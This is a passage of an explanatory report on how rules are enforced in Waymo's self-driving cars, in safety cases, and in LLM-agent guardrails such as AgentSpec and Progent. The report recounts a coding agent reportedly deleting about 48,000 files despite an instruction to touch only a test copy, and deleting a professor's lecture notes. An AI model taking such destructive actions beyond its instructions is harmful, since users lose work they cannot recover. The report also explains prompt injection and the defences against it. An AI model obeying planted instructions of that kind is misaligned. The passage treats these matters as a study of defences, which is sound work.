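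The incidents continued in 2026. The remote agent gave its wrong answer on 12 January, and another incident two days later involved a bus on a special-needs route, according to the NTSB. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that federal investigators added a case from 25 March to their inquiry.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the hotfix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and is still open.

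The hotfix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. If there were, for example, 20 incidents in the two months before the hotfix and 25 in the six school months after it, most would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to about 4. NHTSA's notice gives no total, so the real rates are unknown. The finding does show that the recall didn't end the problem.

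The later incidents may also have had other causes. On 12 January, the car waited until the remote agent answered, so the new ranking may have worked and the car may have failed for a different reason. NHTSA is trying to determine what caused the incidents after the repair.

St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. The 12 citations in the recall fell within 51 days, or about 1.6 a week. If that rate had continued, the chance of two weeks without a citation would have been only about 4 per cent, so two such weeks would be good evidence of some improvement. Showing that the rate had fallen by 90 per cent would take about 18 weeks without a citation, by the same rule of three that applies to deaths per mile. There were roughly 20 school weeks between late March and early November, leaving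 out the summer holidays, which is about long enough.

On that rough calculation, Waymo's record since March is good evidence that citations have become much rarer. It is weaker evidence about violations, because a violation is cited only if someone sees or records it. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on bystanders. The hotfix alone also can't explain the improvement, since incidents continued for at least four months after it. Later software changes may have contributed more.

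Koopman counted two failed fixes and made a rough estimate that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses at perhaps ten times the rate of human drivers. Waymo has maintained that its cars did better than people from the start. Settling the dispute would require counting how many stopped buses the cars encountered, as well as how many they passed.

Koopman also asked whether these were old failures that Waymo had missed or new ones that its testing had not caught. Waymo's account to NHTSA supports the second, at least for the behaviour in the recall. If that account is right, a new release behaved worse than one would expect from the fleet's earlier miles.

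### Closed freeway lanes

Construction zones on freeways led to a longer series of failures. In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into planned construction zones. The software hadn't recognised the signs, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it detected and responded to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes under construction.

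Waymo said the May entries may have happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, because it failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. As with the gates and chains, the two causes need different repairs. Better cone detection wouldn't stop a car from entering a closed lane it had detected in order to avoid a lorry. Giving more priority to staying out of closed lanes could prevent that, but only if the software recognised the closure.

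The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger in one of the cars, Elliot Slade, who said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. This fits the first explanation, since merging traffic is a hazard a car might escape by slipping between two cones. But a passenger can't see what the software has recognised, and a car that misread the cones might behave the same way.

Stopping, the usual fallback, is also less attractive on freeways. At 65 mph, braking gently at 3 metres per second squared takes about 140 metres, and a car stopped in a fast lane endangers everyone behind it. A car that recognises a lane closure late has to brake hard, squeeze into the next lane or drive into the closed one. Any ranking of these options will be wrong some of the time, though driving into a closed lane where people are working should probably come last.

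The June repair addressed both possible causes. The new software was better at recognising construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also slowed the car if it detected that the car might already be inside one. Outside the car, Waymo made changes to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff help more if a car entered a construction zone. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, about five weeks after the May entries.

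The repair didn't last. Eight more closed-lane events followed between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off by cones.

Some of the eleven events may not be failures of the June software, because the June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and the autumn events also involved the sixth. Waymo may have made the same improvements to both systems, but the June filing doesn't cover that.

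The events listed in the second recall begin more than three months after freeway driving resumed, so for a while the repair may have looked successful. A period without incidents is less reassuring here than it was for school buses, because the freeway events come in clusters. All 13 events in the spring happened on three dates. One badly marked closure can involve several cars, as the towed pickup in Phoenix did, and then nothing may happen for weeks until the next one. The calculation for school-bus citations treats incidents as independent, so it would be far too optimistic for freeways.

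Because these incidents cluster, the company could keep the rest of the fleet away from a stretch of road after one car enters a closed lane there, until somebody has checked it. This simple precaution wouldn't help the first car, but in the Bay Area it might have stopped some of the six that followed, if they used the same road and there was enough time between them.

### California's freeway ban

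California's regulator acted before Waymo filed its second recall. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 in San Francisco, according to Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

The patrol vehicles were running a "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on, so that nobody can pass while crews clear debris or deal with a crash. There is no sign or road marking, so drivers are supposed to infer from what the police car is doing that they should stay behind. That inference is hard to write as a condition that code can check.

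On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The order covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, citing both the May entries and the recent ones. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

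Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The suspension didn't affect city streets. On 19 November, Waymo filed the second freeway recall, 26E086. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that at the end of the month Waymo was still working on a final remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

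Waymo responds to the criticism by saying that the closed-lane events involved no collisions or injuries. But eleven events are too few to show that driving into a closed lane is fairly safe. Even if each entry had a one in five chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 9 per cent chance of seeing none in eleven.

Waymo made a similar point about school buses. No collisions resulted from the behaviour that led to that recall, and the sensors and software that detect people kept working while the cars drove past. In December 2025, the company also cited its record of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). A child who ran out from behind a bus would have had some protection. But drivers have to stop for school buses because braking after a child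 appears may be too late. In Santa Monica, a Waymo apparently detected a child as soon as she began to emerge and still hit her.

### When a police officer's order disappears from view

Waymo filed another recall on the same day as the second freeway recall, this one after a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car at an intersection followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Each of the two November recalls appears to cover all 4,488 driverless Waymo cars. Waymo finished updating the hand-signal software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

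A plausible explanation is that an officer's order overrides the traffic light only while the software detects the officer. If a van drives between the car and the officer, the condition "an officer is telling the car to stop" becomes false. If the light is green, the ordinary rule then applies and the car moves off. Waymo hasn't confirmed this explanation or said whether the feature was hand-coded or learned.

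If it is right, the car needed memory more than a better ranking. The order to stop should remain in force after the officer disappears from view, until the officer waves the car on or has clearly left. However, the car may then keep waiting for an officer who has already driven away, unless engineers set a time limit or the car sends a question to remote staff.

### Floodwater

The flood recall involved a hazard that the software detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. RTTNews' *Waymo Recalls 3,800 Robotaxis Due To Flood Risk* reports that the water washed an empty robotaxi into a creek, probably the same one.

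In its filing, Waymo limits the defect to higher-speed roads and doesn't explain why the car didn't stop. Stopping may have conflicted with another sensible aim, which is to avoid sudden stops in fast traffic. A car that stopped for every large puddle on a 40 mph road would cause trouble in any rainstorm. Slowing down looks like a compromise, but it is a bad one in deep water because a slow car can still float.

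On the same day, without waiting for new software, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. These limits narrowed the ODD of all 3,791 cars in the recall. Applying them requires someone to know where and when roads are likely to flood, but doesn't require a car to judge how deep the water is.

This was an interim remedy. In May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) listed the final remedy as still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Waymo submitted its filing 16 days after the incident, too soon to show whether the limits would hold.

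### Which repairs lasted?

Waymo used three kinds of repair: changing what the software prioritises, improving how it recognises a situation, and narrowing the conditions in which the cars drive. The table leaves out the hand-signal update, because it is too recent to judge and Waymo hasn't described what it changed.

| Repair | Problem and date | What happened next | Cost in service |
|---|---|---|---|
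| New priority | School buses, November 2025 | More incidents until at least March 2026, one of them with a different immediate cause | Probably none |
| Better awareness of closures | Phoenix freeways, April 2026 | Seven entries in the Bay Area a month later | Freeway limits while Waymo made the changes |
| New priority and better recognition | Freeway closures, June 2026 | Eleven more closed-lane events from October | About five weeks of restricted freeway driving beforehand |
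| Limits at risky times and places | Flooded roads, April 2026 | Not yet clear | Some fast roads in bad weather |
| Less exposure to closed lanes | Freeway closures, 6 November 2026 | Three more entries within three days | Not stated |
| No freeway driving | All freeways, November 2026 | Cars can't enter closed freeway lanes | All freeway rides, in five areas |

Of these repairs, changing a priority disrupts service the least, because the cars can keep driving everywhere. It is also the right repair when the software has identified the scene correctly but selected the wrong action. But it fixes only the conflict that engineers have found. Ten rules form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 50 rules form 1,225. The school-bus case suggests that a pair can be harmless for years and become dangerous when another part of the software changes, so a developer would have to retest the important pairs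 with each release.

Better recognition helps with every rule that depends on it, but construction zones are particularly hard to recognize. Crews set them up differently each night, and a missing cone or badly placed sign can produce a layout that the training data never contained. Since Waymo improved recognition and changed priorities in the same June update, the autumn events don't show which of the two fell short, or whether there was another cause.

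Narrowing the ODD worked best when the limit was crude. A ban on all freeways needs only a map that shows which roads are freeways. The change on 6 November was apparently more selective, though Waymo's phrase about reducing "exposure" doesn't make clear how the change worked. A selective limit needs up-to-date information about where the closures are, and that information can be wrong if a crew closes a lane an hour early.

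The crude limit, however, stops freeway rides without repairing anything. The cars stayed out of closed freeway lanes in early June because they weren't on freeways, and they eventually started entering closed lanes again after returning to freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts the November suspension as the second halt to freeway rides in California in a year.

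Waymo turned down the Austin school district's request to stop driving during school bus hours. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, also wrote to ask whether Waymo had stopped driving at those times or planned to. If the district had wanted two hours each morning and two each afternoon on school days, the pause would have covered 20 of the week's 168 hours, or 12 per cent. The share of rides lost would probably have been larger, since those hours overlap with commuting.

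Standing down would have prevented violations during those hours, but Waymo would not have found out whether its repair worked on real school runs. Koopman suggested that Waymo could instead have routed its cars away from buses using live positions from school-bus tracking apps, which don't depend on a car recognising a bus, or put safety drivers back in the cars. Safety drivers would have cost more in wages than in lost rides, and the cars could have continued to meet buses with somebody on board to keep them stopped.

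## How does a safety case argue that a learned system with a rule layer is safe enough?

Before a company puts a new software release on the road, or returns its cars to freeways after a repair, someone has to decide that they are safe enough. Developers increasingly record the reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Older industries have done this for much longer. According to Jackson and colleagues, a British government standard requires safety cases for critical systems such as nuclear power plants. They compare the reasoning to structural engineering, where engineers can't build a thousand copies of a skyscraper to see how many fall down, so they argue from the design that it will stand.

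A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. The evidence might be test results, a proof or crash data. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including its assumptions. The top claim is usually that the system poses no unreasonable risk. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) favours this wording because driving can never be free of risk. Engineers can't directly test whether a risk is unreasonable, so they break the top claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to check.

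### The school-bus claim, taken apart

One of those smaller claims might be that the car does not pass a stopped school bus. No amount of evidence can show that this will never happen, so the developer needs a number. Suppose the target is at most one illegal pass for every 10,000 stopped buses. A fragment of the case could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
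| The car's rule matches the law in every state it serves | A legal review of each statute, turned into test cases | A state changes its law |
| The car recognises the bus and its signals in time | Detection rates on real and staged buses, including in glare and rain | Buses unlike any in the tests |
| Once it recognises them, it stops, whatever its other rules require | Tests or a proof of how the rules rank | A new release changes what another component predicts |
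| It stays stopped until the signals end | Simulation, track tests and checks on remote staff | A remote agent wrongly says the signals are off |
| The company finds out about violations | Fleet monitoring, compared with footage from bus cameras | Software that misses a bus also fails to log it |

The argument is that a car with working brakes can pass the bus illegally only if its rule is wrong, it doesn't recognise the situation, something else outranks the rule, or it stops and then leaves too early. The claim holds if these four failures together happen less than once in 10,000 buses, so a recognition failure once in 5,000 would make it false, however well engineers wrote the rule.

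The entries in the last column, which safety engineers call defeaters, matter as much as the evidence. A case that lists none does more to promote the system than to assess its safety. Waymo's school-bus recall involved the defeater in the third row, and the wrong answer in Austin was the one in the fourth. Writing them down wouldn't have prevented either failure, but engineers would have known to retest the ranking when a release changed the predictions.

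### What the standards ask for

Four standards cover most of what a case for a self-driving car has to include:

- ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a computer that crashes or a sensor that fails. Developers have to identify the hazards a fault could cause, rate how serious they are and apply stricter engineering to the worst ones.
- ISO 21448 deals with hazards in a system that has no fault, such as a network that works as designed but doesn't recognise a stop arm. Developers have to search for the conditions that trigger such failures, including ones they haven't thought of yet.
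- ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI components. It asks for safety requirements for each one, evidence that the training and test data are suitable, and monitoring after release.
- UL 4600 asks for a safety case for the whole autonomous product, with long lists of topics it must address, and for an independent assessment. It doesn't set a pass mark for how well the car must drive.

ISO 21448 probably covers the larger share of the problem. In the 2021 disengagement reports, the system had usually worked as designed but wasn't good enough, and clear faults were much rarer.

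### Why a checker is attractive, and what it assumes

A learned planner is hard to fit into a safety case because most of the evidence that it is safe is statistical, and a change to its code can undermine that evidence. A small checker seems to solve this. If it blocks every dangerous plan, the safety case doesn't need any proof about the planner, and the most rigorous proof is needed only for the checker, which is small enough to verify.

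Jackson and colleagues use the term "trusted base" for the part of a system that its safety depends on. Keeping it small saves a lot of money. They report that NASA's flight software cost more than $1,000 per line, compared with $10 to $50 for ordinary software. At $1,000 per line, a 500-line checker would cost half a million dollars and a million-line driving system would cost a billion. In aviation, the Boeing 777 already uses a similar arrangement, with a complex main controller and a second one, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. ISO 26262 also lets developers put the strictest requirements on one of two components, provided they can show the two are sufficiently independent.

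The need for independence is easy to underestimate. Suppose a planner makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles and the checker misses 1 per cent of those errors. If the misses are independent of what caused the error, one dangerous plan gets through every million miles.

Now suppose 20 per cent of the planner's errors come from perception software that the checker also uses, and that the checker misses all of these. If *p* is the planner's error rate, *s* the shared proportion and *m* the checker's miss rate for the remaining errors, then:

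uncaught errors per mile = p × [s + (1 − s) × m]

With these numbers, the bracket is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208, so one error gets through every 48,000 miles. The system is about 21 times worse than the simple calculation suggested. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions:

| Errors from shared perception | Other errors the checker misses | Miles per uncaught error |
|---|---|---|
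| None | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 503,000 |
| 20% | 1% | 48,000 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 50,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 92,000 |

A 1 per cent overlap is enough to double the rate of uncaught errors. At 20 per cent, making the checker ten times better at everything else hardly helps, while halving the overlap nearly doubles the distance between uncaught errors. A developer with that much overlap should therefore pay for separate sensors or perception before spending more on proving the checker correct.

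These figures are invented, and a real checker might catch some of the shared errors. But a developer can easily measure the wrong number by planting faults in the planner while giving both components perfect perception. That test measures the 1 per cent and misses the perception errors that both components make. To measure those, the developer would need to collect real perception errors and count how many the checker also makes. Jackson and colleagues accordingly say that the safety case must justify leaving a component outside the trusted base. They also warn that a second implementation adds less confidence than people often assume.

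### What Waymo and Aurora have published

Waymo barely uses the small-checker argument in what it has published about its safety case. *A Blueprint for AV Safety* summarises the framework Waymo released in 2023, which divides hazards into three layers: the car's architecture, its driving behaviour, and operations such as remote assistance. Waymo repeats its assessment when it enters a new city or adds a new vehicle. It also checks whether the arguments and evidence are credible and whether staff follow the methods described.

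*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains how Waymo decides that a release is ready, using twelve criteria that also form the branches of the safety case. Several address weaknesses in simpler measures of safety. One compares the software with a model of an unimpaired, attentive human in simulated conflicts, so drunk and distracted drivers don't lower the benchmark. Another sets target rates for improper stops, delays and stranded cars, so a release can't score well just because it drives too cautiously.

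The school-bus claim fits most naturally under the criterion on road rules. Waymo identifies the applicable laws and turns them into testable requirements. The release must then reach minimum scores on groups of scenarios. For the behaviours it considers most important, Waymo also compares predicted results with a target, such as a success rate per encounter.

Favarò and colleagues wrote the criteria to apply to any design, so none is specifically about a checker or its independence. The hazard analysis could cover both, but most of the driving criteria are about the behaviour of the whole car. This approach suits Waymo, whose own checker is AI-based.

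At Waymo, the expert responsible for each method reports on the release, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can also approve a release but limit its mileage, cities or speed of rollout. A separate team led by certified safety experts writes the safety case, the methods' owners check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

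People outside Waymo can therefore inspect the criteria and the procedure, but not the targets or the results for any release. For example, they can't tell from these documents whether Waymo has a school-bus target, how strict any such target is, or whether the August 2025 release met it.

Aurora has put its Safety Case Framework online as a tree of claims. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The claims below it are that the vehicles are safe in normal driving, when something fails, and in cases of foreseeable misuse or unavoidable events; that Aurora keeps finding and fixing problems; and that the company itself is trustworthy. Readers can look for gaps more easily in this tree than in Waymo's list of criteria. But the public framework doesn't include test results, so readers can't tell from it how well Aurora has proved its claims.

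### What the auditors examined

In November 2025, Waymo also announced two audits by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, one of its safety case programme and one of its remote assistance (Waymo, 2025). For the safety case, the auditors interviewed staff and read policies on how Waymo creates claims, identifies evidence and manages the process. They compared the programme with guidance from an industry consortium and with ISO 15026-2, a standard on how to structure such a case. For remote assistance, they reviewed training and practices and spent several days watching the operation.

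The audits are useful evidence that Waymo follows an orderly process, but by Waymo's account the auditors didn't retest the driving software or judge whether its targets were strict enough. A company can meet every process requirement and still approve a release that ranks its rules badly. Roughly two months after the remote-assistance audit, an agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the bus in Austin. One mistake doesn't show that the training was poor, but the audit didn't provide an error rate for judging the training.

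An earlier TÜV SÜD review of how Waymo works with emergency services went further by including track tests of whether the car could recognise instructions from officers, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). Waymo's recall over police hand signals followed less than two years later, after a car lost sight of an officer. A track test provides evidence only about the situations it includes, and testers may not think to include a van blocking the car's view of an officer.

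### Who requires a safety case?

California now requires a safety case before a company can deploy self-driving cars commercially. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a "comprehensive description" of the case, covering faults, the safety of the intended function, AI, cybersecurity and operations. The first three correspond closely to the three ISO standards. The department may consult outside experts when it reviews the description.

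California DMV doesn't receive the whole case, however. It says the full evidence can be "highly technical and voluminous", and that companies only have to explain how it supports their argument. The department also chose not to prescribe one standard, because several recognised approaches exist. In its January 2026 draft definitions, it asked for an outline of how the main parts of the system interact, limited to non-proprietary aspects. Such an outline may not show whether the planner and checker share their perception, which was the most important factor in the calculation above.

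| Place | Is a safety case required? | Who judges it? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, under rules adopted on 28 April 2026 | The DMV, from a description |
| United States (federal) | No, though two bills in Congress would require one | Under one bill, largely the manufacturer |
| United Kingdom | The code of practice for trials asks for one; the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves much of the detail to later regulations | The government authorises vehicles under the Act |
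| European Union | Regulation 2022/1426 requires a documented safety concept, which does a similar job | The national approval authority |
| UN vehicle forum | Regulation 157 is similar for automated lane keeping; drafts of a broader regulation centre on a safety case | National approval authorities |

One of the American bills, the SELF DRIVE Act, would cover driverless cars generally. Its January draft would have manufacturers submit their safety cases to NHTSA but let them certify the cases themselves, Smart Cities Dive reports. The bill passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11 in February (The Lobby News, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). The other bill, a large transport package, passed its committee 62 to 2 in May. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard for driverless lorries (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for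 Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers would have to show through a safety case that a lorry is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

The federal government is also working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). An outsider can repeat a behaviour test more easily than they can review a safety case, but the test covers only the situations it includes. Regulators could sensibly require both a behaviour test and a safety case.

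The European and UN regulations define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that this leaves it unclear how to judge driving behavior that accident statistics don't capture. One example is passing a school bus without hitting anyone.

### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that companies assess the safety of their own vehicles. OOIDA, an association of American truck drivers, complains that under the SELF DRIVE Act nobody in government would have to verify a safety case before the vehicles went on the road. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reports that OOIDA compares the bill with the rules for electronic driving logs, where self-certification let through devices with known security weaknesses.

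Koopman, a lead author of UL 4600, supports safety cases but wants assessors who are independent of the developer. Somebody whose job is to finish a case will tend to look for evidence that supports it. Waymo recognises this danger, so it separates the team that writes the case from the people who run the tests. That should reduce unintentional bias, but it helps less with commercial pressure, since the writers, reviewers and board all work for the company whose launch depends on the case's conclusion.

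Waymo defends its secrecy by arguing that industry and regulators need to agree on which measures to use before they agree on minimum scores. It also argues that safety cases give regulators "an unprecedented line of sight" into a company's decision. Both points are reasonable, but neither prevents Waymo from publishing its own targets in the meantime. For example, if it published a target for illegal passes per stopped bus, checking whether its cars met that target would not require an industry-wide agreement.

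Koopman also argues that a good average safety record isn't enough. A fleet could have fewer crashes than human drivers and still drive negligently around school buses, or shift risk from passengers to pedestrians. Favarò and colleagues mostly agree. They say that overall statistics versus good behaviour in individual events is a false choice, and they include both in their criteria.

The remaining disagreement is about what happens when a system has a low crash rate but breaks road rules. Waymo combines its twelve criteria by judgement, and none formally outranks the others. A single event can block a release, and has before, but the published method doesn't guarantee that a serious failure on road rules will. When Waymo answered criticism over school buses by citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries, it used a good average to defend a specific failure. A fixed minimum level of compliance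 with a few laws, which no crash rate could offset, would resolve this, but Waymo would then sometimes have to hold back a release that was safer overall.

### How should a case change after a recall?

A recall usually means that some claim in the safety case was false. Besides correcting the software, engineers need to find out why the evidence for that claim looked good enough and which other claims rely on the same kind of evidence. For example, if testing didn't reveal that getting out of a bus's way could take priority over stopping for it, engineers should recheck every other claim about which of two rules takes priority.

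Favarò and colleagues describe Waymo's safety case as an argument that the company's methods, applied consistently, will keep producing acceptably safe releases. The release that caused the school-bus recall presumably went through those methods, so it is evidence against the process as well as against that version of the software. However, one bad release among many may not be enough to reject the process.

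The revised case should also state in advance what would show that the repair had failed. UL 4600 calls such measures safety performance indicators. Each is tied to a claim and has a threshold beyond which the company must treat the claim as false. The target of one illegal pass per 10,000 stopped buses would work well. By the rule of three, the cars would have to encounter about 30,000 stopped buses without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that they meet this target. If 3,000 cars each encountered one stopped bus per school day, that would take ten school days, whereas evidence about deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

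Until the evidence is available, the company can make a narrower claim by keeping its cars off certain roads or capping their mileage. Regulators can also impose such limits. California's new rules let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, its speed, where it operates or the weather it operates in, according to the agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

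The California DMV says manufacturers must refine a safety case throughout the system's life. The deployment rule specifically requires an updated description when a company applies to change its operating parameters. A hotfix that changes the priority of two rules but not the roads or hours of operation wouldn't clearly require one. Also requiring an update after a recall would close that gap with little extra work, since the company has to investigate the defect anyway.

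The indicator can suffer from a common-cause failure. If the car uses the same perception software to count school buses and to stop for them, then when it fails to recognise a bus and drives past it, the log shows neither an encounter nor a violation. The company would need at least a sample of counts from another source, such as the enforcement cameras on Austin's buses.

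## How are rules enforced on LLM agents, and how well do they work?

An LLM agent affects the outside world only through its tools, so a guardrail can check each tool call before it runs. In tests by their designers, the best guardrails stop nearly all the harmful actions they target. Results are weaker when a model has to turn a written policy into checks. Outsiders have tested only a few designs.

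### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its database by removing unused tables. The agent proposes to delete a table called orders_2019 by making a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here the tool runs database commands, and the argument is `DROP TABLE orders_2019`. The guardrail sits between the model and the database and checks each command before the database can receive it. This is the doer/checker arrangement, with the LLM as the doer and the guardrail as the checker.

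In the rule language of *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule has three main parts: a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as the agent proposing a database command. The check is the predicate, for example "the command deletes a table that isn't on the approved list". If orders_2019 isn't on the list, the predicate is true and the enforcement part determines what happens next:

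- **Block:** the guardrail rejects the call and can tell the agent why, so that the agent moves on to something else.
- **Ask:** the agent waits while a person approves or refuses the deletion.
- **Replace:** the guardrail runs a safer command, such as renaming the table so that staff can restore it later.

AgentSpec also lets a rule send the plan back to the LLM for review, but this review relies on the same model the rule is supposed to check.

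Code can check whether a name is on a list by comparing two pieces of text, and it gets the same answer every time. It is harder to check whether anybody still uses the table. Code could look up when somebody last read it, but a table that the accountants open once a year would look abandoned for most of the year. The guardrail could instead ask another LLM whether the deletion fits the user's request. That LLM might recognise an annual accounts table, but it can also be wrong, and it may give a different answer the next time. The survey of related work in *Think Before You Act* (2026) shows that current systems use both kinds of check.

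An exact predicate can still miss cases. A rule that looks for `DROP TABLE` in database commands won't fire if the agent writes the command into a script and then runs the script, because the tool call that runs it may contain only a file name.

### A rule in code and an instruction in a prompt

A developer could instead write "don't delete any table without permission" in the agent's prompt. The model will usually comply, but the instruction is only more text for it to take into account. If the model misjudges the situation, nothing else stops it from deleting a table.

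In September 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted about 48,000 of a developer's files, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) adds that the agent had explicit instructions to change only a test copy. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders somewhere else. Presumably the test copy contained junctions that led back to the real project, so deleting what seemed to be the copy deleted the originals.

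If so, the agent may have been trying to follow the instruction, and a more strongly worded prompt wouldn't have helped. A rule in code could have failed too. If it only checked that each path began with the name of the test folder, it would have allowed every deletion. A better rule would first work out where each path led. The developer could also have run the agent from an account without permission to change the originals, which would have protected them whatever the agent believed about the folders. The agent deleted about 470 files a second, so a person had little chance to step in.

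The best fallback for a mistaken deletion is a backup that the agent can't reach. In November, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while numbering pages. Cross reports that the professor recovered them only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions.

Prompt instructions reduce some risks. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested them against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent reads. Averaged over five models, a few lines of explicit warnings in the prompt cut the attackers' success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent on tasks and attacks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to them. The warnings' effect on task completion varied widely, with a rise of 42 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a fall of 17 for Gemma 3 12B.

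### AgentSpec: rules that intercept actions

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written AgentSpec rules on a coding agent, a simulated household robot and Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The rules' conditions are written in ordinary code, and checking them took about 3 milliseconds or less, compared with 25 seconds for the coding agent's average task.

The researchers tested the coding agent on 750 dangerous requests from a benchmark called RedCode-Exec. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79 per cent. The paper reports over 90 per cent, which matches the counts if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. The rules required a person to inspect the flagged programs. The researchers did this themselves and let 58 through as harmless.

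One category, deleting sensitive files, is similar to the database example. The agent ran no code for any of the 30 requests in this category, so the test doesn't show whether the deletion rule works.

With the rules on, the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules, it carried out up to 79 per cent of them, depending on the category. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent, a loss of about one in every 13 tasks it could otherwise do.

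The driving test had eight scenarios in which Apollo had crashed, broken a traffic law or got stuck. One rule sets minimum distances for following, giving way and overtaking when a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead, so it affects the plan as Apollo makes it instead of blocking it afterwards. With six such rules, Apollo passed every run. The perfect score is unsurprising because the researchers took both the scenarios and the rules from an earlier project on repairing Apollo's driving.

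Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model were less successful, catching 87 per cent of the risky code and correcting five of the eight driving scenarios. Some were too narrow. A rule to protect configuration files covered the ones named in its examples but missed similar files, and a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Others were too broad. One stopped the robot from pouring anything, even water on a houseplant, and another made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. A human reviewer could have caught most of these mistakes, but would have needed to know what the robot and the car were for.

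### Progent: permissions that change with the task

A fixed list of rules is awkward for an agent that handles many kinds of request, because an action such as deleting a table can be reasonable when the user wants a tidier database but alarming when the user wants a sales report. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), an LLM writes a new set of permissions for each task. These are exact rules about tool names and arguments. Ordinary code enforces them and blocks any call that no rule allows.

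For the database job, the first policy might let the agent list the tables and read the usage log, but not delete anything. Suppose the log shows that nobody has opened orders_2019 for years. The LLM then proposes a new policy that also lets the agent delete that table. Before the new policy takes effect, a solver (a program that works out whether logical conditions can all be true together) checks whether it permits any call that the old one didn't. The new policy does, so it counts as an expansion and needs approval. If a later policy only removes permissions, it takes effect automatically. So if a planted instruction fools the LLM into proposing a dangerous new permission, that permission still needs approval.

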